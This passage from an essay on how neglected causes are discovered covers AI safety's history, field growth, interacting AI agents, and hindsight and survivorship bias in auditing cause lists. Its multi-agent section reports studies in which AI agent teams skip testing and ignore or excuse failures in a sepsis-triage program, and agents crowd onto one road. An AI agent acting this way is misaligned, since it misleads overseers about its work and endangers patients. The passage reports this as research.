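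Rewards for working on AI safety then appeared. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start a center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, which gave doctoral students somewhere to do this work. The same year, a group of researchers, several of them at Google, described parts of the problem as experiments that a student could run, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from switching off its camera so that it sees no mess. Companies also came to need part of the solution, because customers won't buy a chatbot that ignores instructions. OpenAI made ChatGPT helpful partly by training it on people's judgments of which answers were best, a method that grew out of alignment research published in 2017. The share of conference papers on safety more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT became popular.

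Companies have a commercial incentive to solve only part of the problem. A company profits if its model obeys customers today, whether or not the same training would work on a system far more capable than those customers.

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom found the alignment problem by asking what a superintelligence would do. Nobody found it by thinking about incentives, though incentives help to explain why it stayed neglected for so long.

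### How other fields grew or stalled

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how to help a young field grow, so Luke Muehlhauser studied how earlier fields had grown. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he chose cases partly because they resembled the study of AI risk in 2016 and partly because good histories of them were available. They are therefore not a representative sample, and he describes most of his accounts as rough impressions.

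Bioethics comes closest to filling the kind of gap this method looks for. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject instead, and they were ready to help when courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other funders played a major part in this change. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies kept their authority over ethics, and outside bioethicists had much less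 influence there. The contrast is good evidence that the opening came from what American institutions neglected as well as from the new technologies.

A gap between disciplines can also leave a lot of easy work undone. When scholars at the University of Chicago began applying economics to law, Douglas Baird, later dean of its law school, found that one could "just go in and write something revolutionary". He remembers a leading journal accepting an article four days after he had the idea for it. The economist and lawyer Henry Manne then spent years raising money for courses, and 40 percent of federal judges had attended one by 1990.

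Cryonics and atomically precise manufacturing, whose feasibility chemists disputed, grew far more slowly. Muehlhauser found that supporters of both had courted the public before doing much technical work and had spoken dismissively of the scientists closest to their subjects. Those scientists then kept them out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to bar cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Such exclusion could do lasting damage, because a new field usually needs its first recruits and reviewers from neighboring fields. But Muehlhauser is very unsure that the quarrels mattered, and he says doubts about whether either technology would work may fully explain the slow growth.

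His cases also suggest that an idea's success depends partly on who would benefit from it. Neoliberal economists built their influence patiently over decades, but Muehlhauser thinks the largest reason for their success may be that their policies favored big companies and rich people, who could pay to spread them. A problem that nobody profits from solving has no such backers, but the environmental and animal movements show that a cause can grow without them, mainly through many small donors.

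### Harm from AI agents that meet each other

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and companies increasingly have them work in teams and deal with other people's agents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists conflict, collusion and cascading failures among the possible results. Developers get credit and blame mostly for how their own models behave, so nobody gains much by studying what happens when many models interact.

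Even agents that work for the same owner can do worse together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them meant an average cost of at least $1,445. Because no program could meet both goals, the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. When they ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. With two less capable models the gap was 5 points or less, but on a different task Mythos Preview had the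 smallest gap. Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor guide to what a team will do.

Agents in the teams kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely to test the finished program, and more likely to ignore or excuse any failure they found. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and having the project manager write down the safety requirements at the start did. This takes little effort, and any company that runs such a team has a reason to do it.

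AI agents that act for different people have no common manager who could appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users as a group did worse with separate agents in every setting. In the personal assistant setting, the single agent met certain requests about twice as often as the team did. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave agents choosing between two roads the same forecast about the others. They reacted alike and crowded onto one road, which raised the average journey from 64 minutes to 95, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

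Few people seem to work on these problems. Only 19 of the safety papers in Silva's count, under 1 percent, concern them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see some investment in protecting individual organizations but very little in containing harmful behavior across large networks of agents. They note that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one flaw could affect many agents at once. They suggest automatic halts for misbehaving groups of agents, like those on stock exchanges, but warn that the research will not fund itself and describe some of the work needed as a public good. Several of these authors work for insurers or for a company that sets standards for AI agents, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the risk, but their reason for expecting neglect is sound.

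Large companies rarely mention risks from interacting AI agents. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read public documents from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies. They found that 41 acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI, while only one acknowledged risks from interacting agents. None acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI or of concentrating power, which experts had rated among the most severe risks. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample. Still, the pattern fits companies' incentives, since victims of discrimination can sue, while methods for deciding who is responsible for an agent's failure are "still nascent", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

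The evidence that the harm is serious is weaker than the evidence of neglect. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that groups of agents fail in new ways but that there is still little evidence from systems in real use. The experiments here used artificial tasks, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose their sepsis task because earlier researchers had found a gap there.

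### When neglect is a sensible omission

Most topics that no department studies and no company funds aren't worth working on. Engineers don't work on perpetual motion machines, for example, and that doesn't mean their incentives are flawed. A skeptic can argue that someone would already have taken up a neglected problem if it were real and solvable.

How much force this has depends on the rewards. Suppose that half of all proposed problems are real and solvable, and that institutions ignore 95 percent of the rest. If solving a problem would make someone rich, institutions might ignore only 5 percent of the real ones. The chance that an ignored problem is real would then be

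0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 5 percent.

If nobody would gain by solving it, institutions might ignore 90 percent of the real ones, and the chance would be

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49 percent.

When no one is rewarded for solving a problem, its neglect is almost no evidence of whether it matters, and the chance that it does stays close to the original 50 percent. Finding an incentive gap therefore removes a reason to doubt that a problem matters, but any reason to believe it does has to come from evidence about the problem itself.

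Four questions help to tell the two kinds of neglect apart:

| Question | AI alignment in 2009 | Cryonics | Interacting AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would anyone gain by taking the first steps? | Hardly anyone | Few, though success would be worth a fortune | Yes within one company, hardly anyone between companies |
| What do qualified people who have looked at it say? | Doubtful about an intelligence explosion, but in favor of some research | Mostly that preservation does too much damage | That failures occur in tests, with little evidence from real use |
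| Can researchers test a small version now? | Barely | Partly, on animal tissue | Yes, with existing models |
| Have outsiders used the early results? | Hardly at all | Very little | Too early to tell |

Interacting agents look most like an incentive gap, especially when the agents belong to different companies. Cryonics looks more like a field neglected for good reason, because the relevant experts have a specific objection and proving them wrong would bring a large reward. But that reward is distant and the early steps bring little, so the neglect of cryonics is weaker evidence against it than it would be against a drug that could be on sale in five years.

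Alignment in 2009 was harder to judge than it seems now. The lack of work on it was weak evidence against the danger, since hardly anyone would have gained by working on it, but there was also little sign that work would achieve anything yet. The sensible response was probably a small grant to look for a version of the problem that researchers could test, which is roughly what donors paid for in 2016.

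## How hindsight and survivorship distort the record

Donors' 2016 grants to alignment research look wise today, partly because we know the field grew. Vaughan drew three heuristics from causes that effective altruists had already accepted, so they have a similar problem. Past successes can show that such causes often widen the moral circle or involve a new technology, but not how often candidates with the same features fail, and Vaughan did not examine the failures.

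Suppose people propose 100 candidate causes, funders eventually take up ten of them, and nine of those ten widen the moral circle. Anyone who studies only the successes will find that 90 percent of them fit the rule "look for causes that widen the moral circle", but can't tell whether the rule is useful, because that depends on how many of the failures also fit it. If 81 of the 90 failures fit, then nine of the 90 candidates that fit the rule succeed. That is 10 percent, the same as the rate for all candidates, so the rule is useless. If only 18 of the failures fit, then nine of 27 succeed, or 33 percent, which is more than three times the overall rate.

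Survivorship bias, which means judging a method only by the cases people still remember, can make a heuristic look more reliable than it is. If people remember ten candidates that a heuristic produced, and funders took up two, it seems to work 20 percent of the time. If it also produced 40 forgotten candidates that funders never took up, the true rate is 2 in 50, or 4 percent.

In December 2020 Nuño Sempere collected about 100 forgotten candidates in *Big List of Cause Candidates*, mostly by searching the titles of some 4,000 forum posts for phrases such as "new cause" and "neglected". One post proposed approving the antibiotic chloramphenicol as a treatment for heart attacks, and estimated that this would save 400,000 American lives a year for a one-time cost of $25 million. Readers pointed out that the estimate seemed to come from a single study of 21 pigs. Other entries propose helping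 people to fall in love deliberately and replacing email. Few people would think of these if asked what the search for new causes has produced.

### Vaughan's examples ten years later

A fairer test takes a list that somebody wrote in the past and checks everything on it. Vaughan's article lists 11 examples of ideas that the heuristics might lead to. It also mentions AI safety and concern for the far future, but as causes that had already succeeded, so counting them would repeat the mistake of testing the heuristics on known successes.

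| Example from 2016 | Heuristic | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Moral circle | Taken up | A dedicated nonprofit pays for university research |
| Insects | Moral circle | Taken up | A small fund pays for welfare research |
| Digital minds | Moral circle | Taken up | Anthropic has a research program, and several funders support outside work |
| Meditation to make people care more about others | Moral circle | Dormant | Many people meditate, but there is little organized work with this aim |
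| Embryo selection for intelligence | Technology | Taken up | Companies sell embryo tests, and philanthropists have funded research |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Technology | Dormant | One company runs experiments, but almost nobody works on the risks |
| Substitutes for animal products | Technology | Taken up | Companies sell them |
| Ending suffering by changing biology | Technology | Dormant | It has advocates but no large program |
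| The simulation argument | Crucial considerations | Dead end | Nobody has found anything useful to do about it |
| Infinite ethics | Crucial considerations | Dead end | Philosophers discuss it, but donors have not changed their plans |
| Whether civilization would recover from a catastrophe | Crucial considerations | Taken up | A nonprofit, ALLFED, studies how to feed people after one |

Six of the 11 count as taken up, three as dormant and two as dead ends. Those taken up have received very different amounts of support. Wild Animal Initiative has funded 84 research teams and set a target budget of $4.1 million for 2026, according to *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026*. Its *13 new research grants awarded* (2026) reports that it chose 13 more projects in June 2026, worth $727,658 in total, after receiving 400 expressions of interest. For digital minds, the grantmaker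 Longview Philanthropy and two partners announced fellowships and project funding in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. Insect welfare research has received much less. *Help fund insect welfare science*, the Arthropoda Foundation's announcement, says that traditional science funders won't pay for this research.

Six out of 11 is a good result, but it probably overstates how well the heuristics work. Companies were already selling meat substitutes in 2016, so that example was not neglected, and without it the result is five out of ten. More importantly, none of the examples came from the heuristics. Vaughan found them in other people's work, some of it from 1995 and 2003, and sorted them under three headings. Somebody had already thought each idea worth developing at length, so the weakest proposals had dropped out before Vaughan began.

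### Two longer lists

In 2019 Savoie compiled a guide to 15 promising causes. Five ranked high in a survey of effective altruists, five had the backing of at least two major organizations, and five had forum pitches with 50 or more upvotes. The last five on the list, which appear to be the forum pitches, make the best sample because the other ten include climate change and nuclear war, which already had large fields.

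Three of these five had an organization working on them by the end of 2019: widening the moral circle in general, pain relief in poor countries, and using happiness to measure what helps people. Invertebrate welfare has gained staff and money since then. Putting out underground coal fires seems to have gained neither from effective altruists, although Sempere found estimates that China's fires alone produce between 0.3 and 3 percent of the world's carbon dioxide.

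Sempere's list is a harder test because a keyword search picks up bad proposals as well as good ones. The next table covers all 15 entries that Sempere filed under existential risks. Including the whole category avoids selecting only the entries that turned out well, but this category has probably done better than the rest of the list because effective altruists fund it generously.

| Status | Entries | Evidence |
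|---|---|---|
| Already had organized work in 2020 (5) | Food for global catastrophes; growing food in the ocean; keeping industry and the electric grid running; autonomous weapons; AI governance | ALLFED worked on the first three, and campaigners and research centers on the others |
| Taken up since (2) | Recommender systems that serve their users; lasting totalitarianism | A European Union law covers recommender systems, and Forethought studies AI-enabled coups |
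| Dormant (8) | Corporations as a source of catastrophe; ideological control by governments; malevolent leaders; disaster shelters; unknown risks; lessons from international relations theory; brain emulation; atomically precise manufacturing | At most a few researchers work on each, with little dedicated funding |

Of the ten candidates that lacked organized work in 2020, two have gained it, but the list did little to cause either change. The European Commission proposed its rules for recommender systems in the same month that Sempere published, so its officials had clearly taken up the subject independently. Interest in totalitarianism grew along with worries about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* (2024) still included it among causes that "might be full of dead ends".

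The table has no dead ends, which is suspicious. People announce when they start work on a cause but rarely when they give up, so an abandoned candidate looks the same as a dormant one. "Dormant" also means only that no sign of work was found, and a specialist might know of work that would change one or two entries.

### Forecasts of the next cause

Sempere hoped to have people predict which candidates would still look promising after careful research, but by 2022 this had not happened. Wagner (2024) tried something similar in *Wild animal welfare?*, opening 20 questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money. Most are about whether a given cause will receive at least $10 million from effective altruist funders before 2030. Wagner chose this amount to mark the point where a cause moves beyond exploratory research. Another Manifold question, *Which three cause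 areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?*, compares 18 of the causes directly. The table gives the odds for five of them, along with the comparison as of September 2025.

| Cause | Chance of $10 million | Source and date | Chance of being in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal welfare | 71% | Manifold, July 2025 | 31% |
| Mass campaigns for AI regulation | 71% | Manifold, April 2025 | 38% |
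| Digital sentience and consciousness | 69% | Manifold, May 2026 | 19% |
| Raising human intelligence, including embryo selection | 52% | Manifold, January 2025 | 9% |
| Cryonics and brain emulation | 36% | Manifold, August 2025 | 9% |

Very few people have traded on some of these questions, so their odds are weak evidence. In the comparison, Wagner's opening bets moved every cause from 50 percent to 20 percent, so a figure close to 20 percent may mean only that hardly anyone else has bet on that cause.

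Unlike the older lists, the questions have a clear threshold, a deadline and a named judge. But they measure only one kind of support. Money from the Gates Foundation won't count, and presumably neither will anything Anthropic spends on studying its own models, so companies could take up digital minds on a large scale and the answer would still be no. Wagner also hoped that high odds would encourage people to start projects. If they do, a forecast could help bring about the outcome it predicts.

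### Remembering the past as predictable

Fixing the list in advance deals with forgotten failures, but whoever grades it still knows how things turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past outcome as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a short account of a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. Different groups got different endings, so most of the endings were false.

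Fischhoff asked students to estimate the chances of different outcomes in a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using two historical events and two psychiatric cases. Believing that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after early defeats.

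Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but this hardly helped. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. When they had to guess what uninformed students had said, the gap was 8.7 points. In another study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher odds than they had to the events they believed had happened.

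Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. If an informed person in 2008 would have given AI safety a 20 percent chance of becoming a large field, doubling the odds would raise the remembered chance to about a third. Hindsight also changes which facts seem important, and this matters just as much here. AI's profitable early products now look like an obvious reason to have favored it over nanotechnology, but in 2008 they were one fact among many.

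*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counted more than 800 papers that feature the bias, but attempts to repeat the original experiments have given mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) found a clear effect among 890 people. A preregistered study of 431 Brazilians, also titled *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference in its main test and only a small one when the researchers pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Both failed replications added a test of depressive symptoms and describe their main result in nearly the same words, so they may report the same data. The bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many other settings, but the size of the effect in 1975 may not apply to people's memories of AI.

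*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they thought at the time might reduce it. For candidate causes, this means relying more on dated documents, such as the 2008 survey of conference participants in Oxford, than on what veterans recall. Memories of who first worried about COVID-19 also need checking against documents from the time.

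### Support depends on money as well as merit

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, stopped funding a handful of small areas, including wild animals and farmed invertebrates. It described the decision as "not reflective of the value of their work". Wild Animal Initiative lost a funder that had supplied more than half of its budget. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, and guessed that it had also lost support for its work on digital sentience, as it explains in *Has your organisation lost funding*. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, replaced some of the money until the end of 2026.

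Two of the six successes in Vaughan's list came to depend partly on one new foundation, although nobody had learned anything new about whether shrimp or wild rats suffer. They might be dormant if the same audit were repeated in 2028. Good Ventures also said it would not, by default, expand into new causes in the near term, so a cause proposed now has a worse chance of support than an equally good one had in 2016.

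Commercial interest can have the opposite effect. Some parents will pay to choose among embryos, so companies would probably have developed the tests whether or not philanthropists thought them important. Funding and staff levels depend on how persuasive and profitable a cause is, as well as on how sound the concern behind it is, and an audit can't easily separate these factors.

### Several rules, one success

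Even when a success is genuine, it can be hard to say which rule deserves the credit. Vaughan's article links AI safety to all three heuristics, to the technology rule directly and to the other two through concern for the far future. Supporters of other rules can claim AI risk as well:

| Rule | Its claim to AI risk | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a technology | Good asked in 1965 what an ultraintelligent machine could do | Strong, because this is where the idea came from |
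| Reverse an assumption | Yudkowsky stopped believing that a smarter machine would be kinder | Strong, because this turned a hope into a problem to solve |
| Look for crucial considerations | Bostrom argued that the size of the future makes extinction the main concern | Strong for the priority of the cause, but not for its discovery |
| Widen the moral circle | The people at risk include future generations | Weak, because the danger also threatens everyone alive now |
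| Look for gaps in incentives | Universities and companies had little reason to study the problem | Weak, because people noticed this afterward |

Counting the same success for all five rules makes each rule look better. Suppose each rule produced ten candidates, and AI risk was the only success and the only candidate that appeared on more than one list. Each rule would have a success rate of 10 percent, but together they would have produced 46 different candidates and one success, a rate of about 2 percent.

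One could instead ask whether anyone would have recognized the danger without a given rule. Even the strongest claim in the table is uncertain by this test. Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, so someone would probably have reached Good's conclusion without Good. If each rule was necessary at a different stage, dividing the credit among them makes little sense.

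A rule may also be a story that someone tells after the discovery. Singer published *Animal Liberation*, which argued for the interests of animals, in 1975, six years before *The expanding circle*. The reasoning in the two books is similar, but Singer did not find the cause by following a historical trend. Yudkowsky was not working through a list of assumptions when he abandoned the belief in kind machines, and he wrote his account of it years later, in 2008. The best evidence that a method led to a discovery is a record from the time. Kokotajlo's 2021 story contains the question of what chatbots should say about their feelings, but his explanation of how he came to ask it dates from 2026.

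### What a sound test would need

Conservation scientists have come closest to a proper test. Each year since 2009, a panel has chosen 15 little-known issues that could have large effects on wildlife. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the first 15. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged. Later accounts have already begun to leave out the failures. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* mentions the five major issues and the six that grew in importance, but not the other four.

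The conservation panel had a dated list and looked at every item on it, but it had no comparison group. Nobody knows how 15 issues that the panel had turned down would have fared. The review also came partly from people who had made the original choices. A sound test of the rules for finding causes would go further:

1. Write down the candidates on a known date, with the money and staff that each one has at that point.
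2. Record which rule produced each candidate before anyone knows how it will turn out.
3. Ask similar people to propose candidates without using any rule, and mix the two groups together so that graders can't tell them apart.
4. Fix the review date and the meaning of success in advance, and have outsiders grade every candidate. They should give one grade for the support it has gained and another for whether the evidence behind it has grown stronger.

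The test would have to be large. If 20 percent of a rule's candidates succeed and 10 percent of the others do, researchers would need about 200 candidates in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 50 in each group, they could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 33 percent against 10. Sempere's list has about 100 entries, and a panel that invented hundreds more would probably include many weak ones.

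In a simple count, a small fund for insect research and the whole field of AI safety would also each be one success. People who defend these rules mostly hope for a rare discovery of enormous importance, and even a large test could easily include none. If one candidate in 500 matters as much as AI, a test of 400 candidates has a 45 percent chance of including no such candidate.
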